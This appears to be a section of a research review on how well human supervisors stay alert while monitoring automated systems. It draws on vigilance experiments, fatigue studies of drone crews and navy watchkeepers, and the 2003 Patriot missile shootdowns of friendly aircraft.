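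### Looking away and looking back

The best performer was a 19-year-old student with no military experience. Working in an almost silent room, she gave the mission her full attention for 75 per cent of the time and was distracted for only 12 per cent.

The runner-up scored nearly as well, though he was distracted 37 per cent of the time. For about two hours he argued about politics with another participant, with his back to the display, but he turned round to check his mission about 42 times an hour. Whenever he did, the woman he was arguing with turned to a project on her own laptop, and she did not finish among the best.

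Two others of the eight best performers were distracted about 70 per cent of the time. Hart concludes that distraction need not harm performance if people switch back to the task often enough, and Mastracchio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion.

This is plausible, because the length of each absence matters as well as the total. Suppose two supervisors each spend 24 minutes of every hour looking away, the first for a minute at a time and the second in one stretch. If they must answer a silent warning on the display within 12 minutes, the first will always see it in time. The second will answer too late if the warning appears in the first half of her absence, which happens with about one warning in five.

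But the evidence for switching as a strategy comes mainly from studying a few people after they had done well. Other participants may have switched just as often and done badly. The mission was also forgiving, because targets stayed available for a long time and the software could manage without help. A brief glance is enough to notice a new target, but it may not reveal that a position has stopped updating or that a ship is slowly closing on a steady bearing.

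### Two hours with unreliable software

The MIT planner was imperfect, but Hart didn't vary how often it was wrong. An experiment at the University of Central Florida did. In it, 131 psychology students supervised four simulated aircraft for two hours, with about two small tasks a minute. That is far busier than the MIT mission, though the students rated the workload at only about 36 out of 100.

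Two of the tasks used pictures from the aircraft. In one, students had 30 seconds to count the green diamonds among other symbols. In the other, they had 20 seconds to check whether the software had correctly marked the enemy tanks, which looked much like the friendly ones. Each task came up about 60 times. The software recommended an answer, and the student either confirmed it or chose another. The software was right about 87 per cent of the time for 67 students and 60 per cent of the time for the other 64.

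Students made more mistakes on both tasks when the software was less reliable. The table shows how accuracy on the tank task changed compared with the first 15 minutes, in standard deviations. A change of −0.2 is a small fall and −0.8 a large one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Minutes into the session | Software right 87% of the time | Software right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
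| 15–30 | −0.79* | −0.29 |
| 30–45 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 45–60 | −0.09 | −0.62* |
| 60–75 | −0.47* | −0.53* |
| 75–90 | −1.02* | −1.04* |
| 90–105 | −0.37 | −1.99* |
| 105–120 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

With the less reliable software, accuracy did not decline in the first 45 minutes, was lower for the next hour and then recovered completely. With the more reliable software, it declined less consistently. Accuracy on the easier counting task fluctuated in the first hour but showed little lasting decline. Each 15-minute period contained only seven to nine pictures of each kind, so a few difficult ones could explain some of the dips, especially those that appear in both groups.

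The recovery at the end probably came from motivation. Students could see on the map that the aircraft were nearing the end of their routes and may have made a last effort. A naval supervisor also knows when her watch ends, so a navy that tested alertness just before handover might find her at her best and miss an hour of poor attention in the middle.

The students also opened fewer of the pictures in time after the first 45 minutes, whichever software they used. They reported a large drop in energy, motivation and concentration over the session, but no increase in distress. This looks more like disengagement from having too little to do than strain from overload.

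On the tank task, the students confirmed fewer of the software's recommendations as time went on, particularly when it was right only 60 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected tired students to rely on it more, because accepting a recommendation takes less effort than checking the picture. At first the students accepted its recommendations too often for its accuracy, and by the end too rarely. The researchers suggest that judging the software's advice may have felt like an extra task, which tired students dropped.

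Even the better software in this experiment was wrong about once in every eight pictures, so students had plenty of evidence against it. A vessel's software may be right for months, giving a supervisor little reason to doubt it, so the experiment doesn't show that over-trust generally fades with time. The finding applies better to a poor sensor or a new classifier, because a supervisor who has seen it fail repeatedly may begin to ignore it even when it's right.

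### Who copes well with little to do

Sources disagree most about how video games affect performance. An anonymous Royal Navy writer thought young sailors had gained useful instincts from their PlayStations, but in Hart's experiment people who played at least weekly did worse at destroying hostile targets. After allowing for how busy they were, they scored about 0.5 points worse on average, on a scale from 0 to 2. Hart suggests that they were used to constant stimulation from games.

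This result is too weak to count against recruits who play games. Only ten participants played that often, and gaming did not predict how well people found targets or kept track of them. Two of the eight best performers were gamers, about as many as expected, since a third of all participants were gamers. In the Florida experiment, self-rated skill at shooting games predicted neither accuracy nor missed pictures. In an earlier, much busier version of that simulation, skilled players were more accurate on the tank task. Playing games may therefore help people supervise a crowded display but do little when the display is quiet.

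Personality has been no more useful for prediction. In the Florida experiment, none of the five broad traits that psychologists commonly measure predicted performance. Students who missed more pictures felt more distressed afterwards, but missing pictures may have caused some of that distress. Hart cites a laboratory study in which people less prone to boredom were better at detecting flickers. But in a later MIT experiment with nine students, the best and worst performers were equally prone to boredom.

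Six of Hart's eight best performers had military experience, a higher proportion than among the participants as a whole. Military training may have taught them to persist with dull work, but eight people are too few to show this, and the winner had no military experience. These results don't give a navy a good reason to select supervisors by questionnaire. Watching candidates through a long, quiet exercise would at least test their ability to stay attentive, although these experiments don't show whether someone who stays attentive once will do so again.

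### Bells, buttons and sensors

The runner-up's habit of looking back gave the MIT group an idea for a remedy. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested whether chimes could get other people to do the same. Nine students each completed two four-hour sessions on the simulator, one with chimes and one without. The chimes sounded like a doorbell and played through wireless headphones at a rate that rose and fell in a repeating cycle.

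The chimes made no significant difference to performance or attention, and average scores were slightly lower with them. Some students found them confusing because they were already looking at the display when a chime sounded as a reminder to pay attention. Only one student's attention followed the rhythm of the chimes, and he was the least attentive of the nine in the session with chimes. He scored above the group's average with chimes and below it without them. But his own score was lower with chimes, which he had in his first session, so his case is weak evidence that they help.

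The participants happened to be distracted for only 12 per cent of the time, so they had little need of a reminder. With nine people, the experiment could have detected only a large benefit from reminders anyway. Mkrtchyan and colleagues also mistakenly write that the runner-up, who inspired the experiment, was distracted for about 45 per cent of the time and attentive for 37 per cent. The thesis gives these figures the other way round.

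A chime that depends only on the clock gives the supervisor no information about the vessel. Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest linking alerts to the mission or to how the person has been using the display. For example, a control station could sound an alert when nobody has opened the radar display for ten minutes and another ship is coming within five miles. The supervisor would then know why the alert had sounded and would be less likely to ignore it.

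Some trains have a simpler device, a button or pedal that the driver must press from time to time. Pressing it can become a habit that takes almost no thought, so a driver may be awake enough to press it without having noticed the signal ahead. A control station could instead require the supervisor to answer a question, such as the bearing of the nearest ship. A correct answer would show that the supervisor had looked, though frequent questions would themselves be distracting.

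Sensors could in principle monitor attention without interrupting anyone. In a study that Hart describes, 15 people listened and watched for targets on a simulated sonar in 28-minute sessions. Electrical signals from just two places on the scalp tracked their error rate from minute to minute. But the researchers used sessions with at least 25 missed targets, so they had many lapses to compare with the brain signals. A quiet watch offers few chances to check whether the sensor is right. The mixed readings from the train drivers described earlier are another reason for caution.

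Even an accurate sensor would give mostly false warnings if lapses were rare. Suppose it checks a supervisor once a minute for four hours, detects 90 per cent of her lapses, and wrongly reports a lapse in 5 per cent of the minutes when she is attentive. If she is inattentive for 24 of the 240 minutes, it will give about 22 correct warnings and 11 false ones. If she is inattentive for only five minutes, it will give four or five correct warnings and about 12 false ones, so more attentive supervisors would have more reason to ignore it.

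An eye-tracking camera that gave a warning at every look away from the display would have warned the second-best performer in the room more than 40 times an hour during the political argument. A warning after several minutes without a glance at the display would be more useful, but it still wouldn't reveal whether someone looking at the display was thinking about it.

Changing the supervisor's work may be more promising than monitoring the supervisor. In one simulation with uncrewed aircraft, people detected fewer threat warnings as a session of about half an hour went on. A later version let them destroy each threat with the mouse after detecting it, and the decline disappeared. Hart goes further and suggests software that hands some tasks back to the supervisor when she has too little to do. On a vessel, those tasks would need to improve her knowledge of the situation. For example, she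 could identify a contact from the camera before the software shows its own label.

### From students to trained crews

The two MIT experiments show how much the results depend on who takes part and how researchers measure attention. They used nearly the same simulator for the same length of time and required similar work.

| | Hart | Mkrtchyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 9 |
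| Four-hour sessions each | 1 | 2 |
| Required utilization | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Total utilization | 11.4% | 14.6% |
| Directed attention | 34% | 64% |
| Divided attention | 22% | 24% |
| Distracted | 44% | 12% |

The nine students were paid more and had a camera each, and they were less prone to boredom than the average American. The definition of distraction probably mattered too, since Hart counted people as distracted whenever they weren't looking at the display, while Mkrtchyan and colleagues counted them only if they weren't in a position to see it. The assumption that supervisors will be distracted 44 per cent of the time is therefore a poor basis for planning a control room. The finding that participants made themselves several times busier than necessary is more reliable, because it appeared in both experiments.

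Trained crews would probably do better in some respects than the participants, who had at most a few hours' practice, no senior officer in the room and no lives depending on them. A navy can ban phones and laptops, and a professional supervisor knows which parts of a quiet display to check again. But banning phones doesn't make the display more interesting, so some supervisors might daydream instead, which is harder for a watch officer to spot.

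Experience could also make attention worse. The nine students gave the display their full attention for about 70 per cent of their first session but only 58 per cent of their second. Several said they now knew the system and no longer needed to watch it so closely. A supervisor on her hundredth quiet watch may feel even less need to look than the students did after one session. Unlike them, she may also be working at night, on too little sleep.

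Neither the MIT nor the Florida experiments tested whether people would notice a rare failure and intervene. Participants at MIT searched for targets they knew might appear, and the Florida software made errors every few minutes. Catching such errors is different from recognising that a vessel has begun a bad turn after weeks of good service. The most serious failures in Hart's experiment were unplanned software crashes that caused the loss of nine participants' results.

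## Field studies of drone crews and ships' watches

Participants in the simulator experiments supervised vehicles for only a session or two, but a naval supervisor may do the job for months, often at night and on too little sleep. Researchers can study those conditions only by following people at work, which means they cannot control the hours or workload. The fullest evidence comes from American drone crews, who work long shifts at screens on land, and from sailors who stand watches aboard warships.

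### Predator crews before and after a shift

For *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (2006), Tvaryanas, Lopez and colleagues tested 28 members of crews that flew Predator drones over Iraq and Afghanistan. The tests took place at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in April and May 2005. Twelve of the participants were pilots, three were intelligence specialists, and 13 were sensor operators, who control the aircraft's cameras. The squadron had operated around the clock at a wartime pace for more than three years.

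The day shift ran from 06:30 to 15:00, the evening shift from 14:30 to 23:00 and the night shift from 22:30 to 07:00. Pilots and intelligence specialists moved to a different shift every one or two weeks, while sensor operators moved every three months.

Everyone took the same tests before and after a shift. The main one was the psychomotor vigilance task, a ten-minute reaction test known to be sensitive to lost sleep. Numbers start counting up in a small window at unpredictable moments, and the person presses a button to stop them. The crews also did mental arithmetic and rated their mood, and the pilots flew a short manoeuvre in a simulator.

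| Measure | Change from before to after the shift |
|---|---|
| Average reaction time | 10.9% slower |
| Fastest tenth of reactions | 7.1% slower |
| Slowest tenth of reactions | 17.8% slower |
| Correct sums per minute | 5.1% fewer |
| Error in airspeed (pilots) | 185% larger |
| Error in altitude (pilots) | 16% smaller |
| Error in heading (pilots) | 5% smaller, not statistically significant |

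Tvaryanas, Lopez and colleagues attributed the differences in reaction time to more frequent lapses of attention, which they defined as responses that took longer than half a second, rather than to a general slowing. Their results don't fit this explanation well, because the number of lapses did not rise significantly over the shift and even people's fastest reactions got slower.

The slowing is small. For someone who normally reacts in a quarter of a second, 10.9 per cent is about 27 thousandths of a second, which makes no difference to a supervisor who has 12 minutes to deal with a merchant ship. It is useful as a sign that the crews were in a worse state at the end of their shifts than at the start.

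The simulator results are more useful for console design. Pilots had 90 seconds to descend 300 feet, gain five knots and turn through 90 degrees, each at a constant rate. Their display showed how fast altitude and heading were changing, but they had to work out the rate for airspeed themselves, and only their control of airspeed got much worse. Practice probably explains the small improvement in altitude. The study had only 12 pilots, so the finding needs repeating, but it suggests that a tired supervisor will do better if the console shows that a pump is warming by two degrees an hour than if she has to calculate the rate from the readings.

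### Day, evening and night

Reactions slowed most over the night shift. The researchers fitted an equation that predicts a person's reaction time after a shift from their reaction time before it. For someone who starts at 250 milliseconds, it gives about 255 after a day shift, 275 after an evening shift and 295 after a night shift.

The evening figure is less reliable than it looks because the equation adds the same amount from day to evening as from evening to night, which puts evening midway between the other two whatever the crews' results were. In the raw results, crews had fewer lapses after an evening shift than after a day or night shift. Day crews had to be at work by 06:30, which cuts into sleep, and they tended to report the most fatigue, though the differences between shifts were not significant.

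People's overall mood got significantly worse over the night shift but not over the day or evening shifts. Night crews also had the lowest "predicted work effectiveness", but this adds little because the software bases its prediction on the time of day and a person's sleep record, so people who worked at night were bound to score lower.

The evidence against fast rotation is weak. Confusion and low mood increased over a shift among people who rotated every week or two, but not among those who rotated every three months. However, all the pilots were in the fast group and all the sensor operators in the slow one, so the difference could come from the job. Pilots were also older on average, and the squadron was short of them. Reaction times did not differ significantly between the groups. Wrist monitors, which estimate sleep from movement, showed higher sleep efficiency in the fast group. Its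 members slept for roughly 71 per cent of their time in bed, compared with 58 per cent in the slow group.

### Boredom and chronic fatigue

Two-thirds of the participants rated their work as moderately boring or worse. The share was 92 per cent among pilots and 62 per cent among sensor operators, possibly because a sensor operator has a camera to point, while a pilot has little to do when the aircraft is circling on autopilot. A supervisor's work during a quiet watch is more like the pilot's.

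Crew members who found the work more boring had slower reactions, but they were already slower when they arrived. The correlation between boredom and reaction time was about the same before the shift (0.43) as after it (0.42), and boredom was not related to how much a person slowed down during the shift. The researchers treat the correlation as a warning about performance, but perhaps tired people react slowly and also find dull work harder to bear. Questionnaires about people's general tendency to be bored did not predict who would find the job boring, which is another reason not to use them to select supervisors.

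The crews were also much more tired than other aircrew. Tvaryanas, Lopez and colleagues compared them with 44 people who flew in AWACS radar aircraft and had frequent, lengthy deployments. On questionnaires, about 54 per cent of the Predator crews and 7 per cent of the AWACS crews showed signs of shift work sleep disorder, in which working hours persistently disrupt sleep and alertness, though these results are not diagnoses. The researchers defined normal fatigue using the AWACS crews' own scores, so few of those crews were likely to fall outside the normal range, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

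Surprisingly, the Predator crews' reaction times before a shift were no worse than those of rested pilots in an earlier study, and the crews slept about seven hours a day. Chronic fatigue of this kind may affect mood and family life well before it affects results on a ten-minute reaction test, so a navy that relied on such a test could miss it.

Every pilot and sensor operator was within the Air Force's limits on flying hours. Those who flew more hours were not more fatigued on any measure, and those who had flown more in the previous month felt less fatigued before a shift. Flying hours are therefore a poor guide to how tired a shift worker is.

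### A new schedule and the same fatigue

After the 2005 study the squadron changed its shifts. Pilots had worked five days, taken one off, worked another five and taken three off, changing shift each week. Under the new schedule everyone worked six days, had three off, and changed shift once a month. Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues surveyed 37 pilots and 29 sensor operators in December 2006 and found that fatigue was essentially unchanged (*A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System*, 2008).

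The study tested slower rotation only for pilots, who went from changing shifts weekly to monthly. Sensor operators had been changing shifts every three months, so the monthly schedule made their rotation faster. If pilots benefited and sensor operators suffered, the two effects could have cancelled out in the average.

Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues blame the fatigue on a shortage of people. The squadron had 6.8 crews for each control station, while its command required 12. They also used the prediction software to compare four schedules, and none did better than the existing one. Permanent night shifts matched it, but only if people kept sleeping by day on their days off, and 40 per cent of the crew said they rarely or never kept to the sleep times they used when working. The shortage is a convincing explanation, since changing the rota can't give people enough rest when there are too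 few of them to cover the work, but nobody tested it by adding crews to see whether fatigue went down.

Twenty-seven of the 66 respondents, or 41 per cent, reported a moderate or high chance of dozing off while sitting in the control station "during a period of high boredom". Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues describe this as the chance of falling asleep while operating an armed aircraft, but the question was milder and did not mention flying. They had added the question to a standard sleepiness questionnaire without validating it. Still, the answers fit the rest of the survey, in which nearly half scored high enough on the standard questions to raise concern about their work, and 30 per cent said they sometimes or often napped on duty.

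### Twelve-hour shifts

A decade later, a squadron flying the larger MQ-9 Reaper had gone from eight-hour to 12-hour shifts because it had more missions than crews. People worked five shifts in a row, then had two days off. Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford (2018), in *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels*, surveyed 72 of the squadron's 145 pilots and sensor operators over three days and interviewed them during their breaks.

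Pilots reported being very or extremely fatigued on about 34 per cent of pre-mission questionnaires and 62 per cent of post-mission ones. For sensor operators, the figures were about 17 and 38 per cent. Scheiman and colleagues present these as shares of people, but 61.7 per cent is 29 out of 47, and only 34 pilots took part. The percentages must therefore count questionnaires, and some pilots filled in several. Pilots also seem to have completed 64 questionnaires before missions but only 47 after. If the most exhausted pilots went home without filling one in, the true post-mission figure was higher.

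Crew members also rated how well they could do their jobs at different points in a shift, from −3 for their worst to 3 for their best.

| Average rating | At the start | After 3 hours | After 6 hours | After 9 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning start | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Evening start | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −1.5 |

On both shifts, people thought they were at their best after three hours and at their worst at the end of the shift. Those who started in the evening thought they declined sooner. In interviews, they often said the change came at around six hours and that the fourth 12-hour shift in a row was the hardest. Several worried about falling asleep on the drive home.

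The researchers did not check these opinions about performance against anything the crews did. The participants also knew that their leaders were worried about the longer shifts. Scheiman and colleagues recommend a return to eight-hour shifts, which is sensible given how exhausted people were, but they had no eight-hour group for comparison. The Predator crews, whose shifts lasted eight and a half hours, were chronically tired too.

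The squadron had fitted blue lights in its control stations to reduce fatigue, but 87 per cent of respondents reported no effect or a neutral one. Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues had recommended bright light on night shifts because it helps to reset the body clock. People can't easily feel whether that is happening, so the answers show only that the crews did not notice a benefit.

Scheiman and colleagues cite earlier surveys of burnout among Air Force drone personnel. Of those on active duty, 26 per cent reported high emotional exhaustion and 17 per cent high cynicism about their work, compared with 14 and 7 per cent in the part-time Air National Guard and reserves. The people surveyed mainly blamed long hours, rotating shifts and too few colleagues. Some of the other causes would not apply to most vessel supervisors. Reaper crews watch people die on their screens, and this squadron was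 based near a small town where little stayed open after a late shift. The crews also complained of coming home from a military operation every day to a family that expected them to do the housework, and many supervisors ashore would share that complaint.

### Watches at sea

Sailors at sea have no commute, but they have other duties between watches. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, the Navy's standard working week is 81 hours. Researchers at the school have spent years comparing watch schedules, which sailors describe by the number of hours on and off. Three on and nine off, for example, means two three-hour watches a day.

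| Hours on/off | Length of the cycle | Watch per 24 hours | Starting times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/9 | 12 hours | 6 hours | The same every day |
| 6/6 | 12 hours | 12 hours | The same every day |
| 5/10 | 15 hours | 8 hours | Repeat every five days |
| 5/15 | 20 hours | 6 hours | Repeat every five days |

If a sailor on 5/15 starts a watch at 00:00 on Monday, her next watches begin at 20:00 on Monday, 16:00 on Tuesday, 12:00 on Wednesday, 08:00 on Thursday and 04:00 on Friday. She has to sleep at a different time each day, even though she has fifteen hours off between watches.

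The body clock, which makes people sleepy at night and alert by day, runs on a cycle of about 24 hours and adjusts slowly. A sailor on a 20-hour schedule will therefore sometimes be trying to sleep when her body is ready to be awake, and standing watch when it is ready for sleep. A schedule that repeats every 24 hours lets her sleep at the same time each day. A watch at 04:00 still isn't easy, but she has a chance to adapt to it.

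Nita Shattuck, a professor at the school, and her student Matt Yokeley proposed replacing 5/15 with 3/9. They spent four weeks aboard the destroyer Jason Dunham, tested sailors on both schedules, and found them more alert on 3/9, which puts their watches at the same times every day. Both schedules require six hours of watch a day, so total watch time doesn't explain the difference. But 3/9 also cuts each watch from five hours to three, so some of the benefit could come from shorter watches. This account comes from the school's own news service and doesn't include figures for how much alertness improved.

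Shattuck and Matsangas (2014), in *Work and rest patterns and psychomotor vigilance performance of crewmembers*, compared two watch schedules aboard the same ship near the Persian Gulf in November and December 2012. Of 52 watchkeepers, 41 worked three hours on and nine off (3/9), and the other 11 worked six on and six off (6/6). Both schedules keep the same hours every day, so the comparison tests whether six hours of watch a day is better than 12 but can't show the effect of a 24-hour cycle. The 6/6 group was small, and if they also did different jobs, that alone could affect their sleep and reactions. Their schedule also amounts to 84 hours of watch a week, which is more than the standard working week before any maintenance or training.

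Aboard the aircraft carrier Nimitz, Shattuck, Matsangas and Powley studied 77 sailors in the reactor department who worked five hours on and ten off. The sailors got about seven hours of sleep, much the same as the Predator crews, but they had to keep changing when they slept because each watch on a 15-hour cycle starts nine hours earlier by the clock than the last. A navy that checked only total sleep would miss this problem.

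Fixed schedules can take different forms. The Naval Postgraduate School reported that sailors aboard another destroyer, the Stockdale, stood watch for three hours, had three off, stood another three and then had 15 hours free. This schedule has the same six hours of watch a day as 3/9, but most of the time off comes in one long break instead of two nine-hour ones. It would particularly suit supervisors ashore, who could go home between duties. The school's *Knowledge Center* also lists a 2021 comparison of Swedish and American sailors on a fixed schedule of four hours on and eight off, and a study of how sailors aboard the cruiser Shiloh responded to 3/9.

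After two fatal collisions in 2017, the US Navy adopted a fatigue policy for its surface ships that favours watch schedules built on a 24-hour day. The Government Accountability Office later found that many officers still slept too little and that ships were short of crew. The Predator squadron had the same problem. A ship with too few qualified watchkeepers has to give each of them more hours, and a regular schedule only partly makes up for this.

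Longer studies may show how well regular schedules work in practice. DVIDS describes one in which sailors aboard four warships, including the Jason Dunham, wear rings that track their sleep and answer questionnaires about their watches and work. The study is part of a larger project that follows more than 1,000 service members.

### Long monitoring or lost sleep?

A supervisor who reacts slowly at 07:00, at the end of an eight-and-a-half-hour night shift, may have a vigilance decrement from monitoring for too long without a break. Her body clock is also near its lowest point, and she may have slept badly for several days. If she got up at 14:00 the day before, she has been awake for 17 hours. A colleague who got up at 05:00 for a day shift of the same length has been awake for only ten hours when it ends at 15:00. If the night supervisor does worse, the length of the shift can't be the whole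 reason.

Testing people before and after a shift controls for some of the differences between individuals, but not for the time of day. The Predator day crews took their first test around 06:30, after an early start, and their second in mid-afternoon. Many people are still sluggish at 06:30, so becoming more alert later in the day could have hidden some of the effect of the work. The night crews were tested in late evening and again in early morning, which would have made the effect of the work look worse than it was.

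The crews also took the second test after they had left their consoles. Mackworth's participants recovered completely after half an hour's rest, so much of any vigilance decrement could have worn off before the test began. The slowing that remained is better evidence of fatigue than of a vigilance decrement. For the same reason, a supervisor could pass a reaction test after a shift in which she had missed several things.

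Tvaryanas, Lopez and colleagues argue that most of the slowing probably happened early in the shift, because the time between the two tests did not help predict the result. That is too much to conclude from 28 people who worked shifts of similar length. The researchers would have needed to test people partway through the shift.

In a study described by Tvaryanas, Lopez and colleagues, Barnes and Matz came closer to separating the causes by comparing US Army drone crews on flights of eight to ten hours with crews on three-hour flights. At night, crews on the long flights became worse at detecting and recognising targets and slower to react, while crews on the short flights did not. This suggests that long duty during the body clock's low point does more harm than night work alone. The Reaper crews' ratings fit this, since they expected to decline on both shifts but sooner on the overnight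 one. Neither study shows what happens within the first half-hour of monitoring, when laboratory participants lose most of their accuracy.

Changes in workload can also be mistaken for effects of the time of day or the length of a shift. Reaper crews said that they noticed fatigue during lulls and that it faded when there was a sudden burst of action. If missions are quieter at night, crews will seem to get worse because of the hour when the cause is having less to do. If a shift ends with a difficult landing, they may seem tired because that last task was hard.

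Errors can also come early in a spell of duty. Tvaryanas, Lopez and colleagues cite a study of air traffic controllers in which errors were most frequent in the first 15 minutes after a controller took over a position, and nearly half came within the first 30. If controllers usually worked for about an hour at a time, nearly half would be expected in the first 30 minutes, but the cluster in the first 15 suggests that people make mistakes while they are still building up a picture of the traffic. Changing supervisors frequently could therefore reduce errors late in a watch but increase errors just after a handover.

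No published field study appears to have followed people who supervise uncrewed vessels on real watches. Drone crews are the closest match for a supervisor ashore in hours, equipment and home life, though their aircraft often need more attention than a vessel in open water. The warship studies are a better guide to how a supervisor aboard a mother ship would sleep, but the sailors in them were running reactors and standing ordinary watches, so they had more to do and see than someone at a quiet console.

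A navy could do such a study fairly cheaply, because the control station already records much of what researchers would need. The navy would have to log each supervisor's breaks as well as the start of her watch, have her wear a sleep monitor, and insert an occasional artificial contact at different hours. If it also randomized the timing of breaks, it could compare supervisors who had been monitoring for 20 minutes with those who had been monitoring for two hours, at the same hour of the night and after similar sleep.

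## Accidents in which a supervisor was meant to step in

Accident investigators can reconstruct a single failure in far more detail than a survey of tired crews allows. They can use recordings and interviews to establish what the machine did, what the display showed and when the supervisor acted, and they can usually propose a cause. They can't work out how often supervisors fail, because nobody investigates a watch on which the supervisor noticed the machine's error and corrected it.

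This also makes it hard to tell how dangerous a particular habit is. Suppose supervisors were looking away in six out of ten accidents. If they look away for 60 per cent of an ordinary watch, an accident is no more likely while they are looking away. If they look away for 20 per cent, an accident is six times as likely while they are doing so. The accidents alone can't show which is true.

### A Tornado over Kuwait

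During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system in which a computer classifies what the radar detects and a small crew supervises from a control station. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which it can't fire until a person authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*).

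At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight at them. The crew sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no answer and launched. They had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

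The British board of inquiry found faults in almost every part of the arrangement:

- The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, and was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it. The board thought it should have been limited to the known Iraqi threat.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted way of identifying friendly aircraft.
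- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they had a poor picture of what else was flying.
- The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm.

The board judged that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It also criticised the rules for firing, the route planning and the instructions to aircrew about flying without working identification equipment.

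US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a narrower explanation. It blamed the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also found that the crew had followed the rules, but its findings are more useful for designing a course or a console because they explain why following the rules led to the wrong decision.

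### The meaning of an unanswered challenge

The crew treated the lack of a reply to its identification signal as a sign of an enemy, which was risky with so many friendly aircraft flying. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. If the identification equipment had failed on one sortie in a thousand, about 41 friendly flights would have given no reply, more than four for every missile. The committee did not publish the failure rate, but it found that the encrypted identification system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises.

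A supervisor of an uncrewed vessel faces a similar problem when a contact isn't broadcasting its position. The contact may be hiding, or its transmitter may be broken. A course should teach her how common each explanation is in the waters she is watching.

These accidents are hard to express as a rate. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) reports that US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, two of which (18 per cent) were against friendly aircraft. Those two shootdowns also amount to about one per 20,500 friendly sorties. Judging the crews as supervisors would require the share of false alarms they failed to catch, which neither figure measures. To calculate it, investigators would have to know how often crews doubted the computer and held fire, and they may have done so many times. A news account reposted by the AI Incident Database quotes a reporter who was with a Patriot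 unit and described operators wondering whether the missiles on their screens were real.

### Two accounts of the second shootdown

On 2 April, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command found that one battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Because their readings agreed, everyone became "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two missiles launched, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Central Command's public summary did not explain why trained people had mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile.

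Hawley gives a different account. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that people could check again before anything fired. The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that investigators later traced to radar interference. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile searched for a target with its own seeker and found White's aircraft.

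Both accounts involve false confidence but suggest different remedies. If Central Command is right, crews needed practice at telling an aircraft from a missile. If Hawley is right, the officer needed to know what his order would do in the batteries' current mode, and he needed a console that showed this before he gave it. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's summary, according to which the centre ordered the battery "to launch status". That wording fits Hawley's account but doesn't show what the officer intended.

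The accounts also differ on blame. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, a judgment Hawley considers hindsight. Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts can be true if commanders rejected the board's recommendation.

In either version, agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two batteries with the same software and the same kind of radar can make the same mistake for the same reason. Two observers who are each wrong once in a hundred times will both be wrong only once in ten thousand if their errors are independent. A vessel's supervisor should likewise put more weight on a camera that confirms the radar than on a second display of the same radar track.

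### Hawley's argument

Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, mostly for the US Army. He argues that the shootdowns were predictable, and says he warned of such errors in an unpublished 1992 paper.

According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and tracks are more ambiguous. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for people to manage each step, so crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. By his account, the Army was so pleased with the results that it came to trust the automation without question, and then cut its crews' training and experience.

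After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked researchers how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) recommended giving crews real oversight of the system and requiring them to have more expertise.

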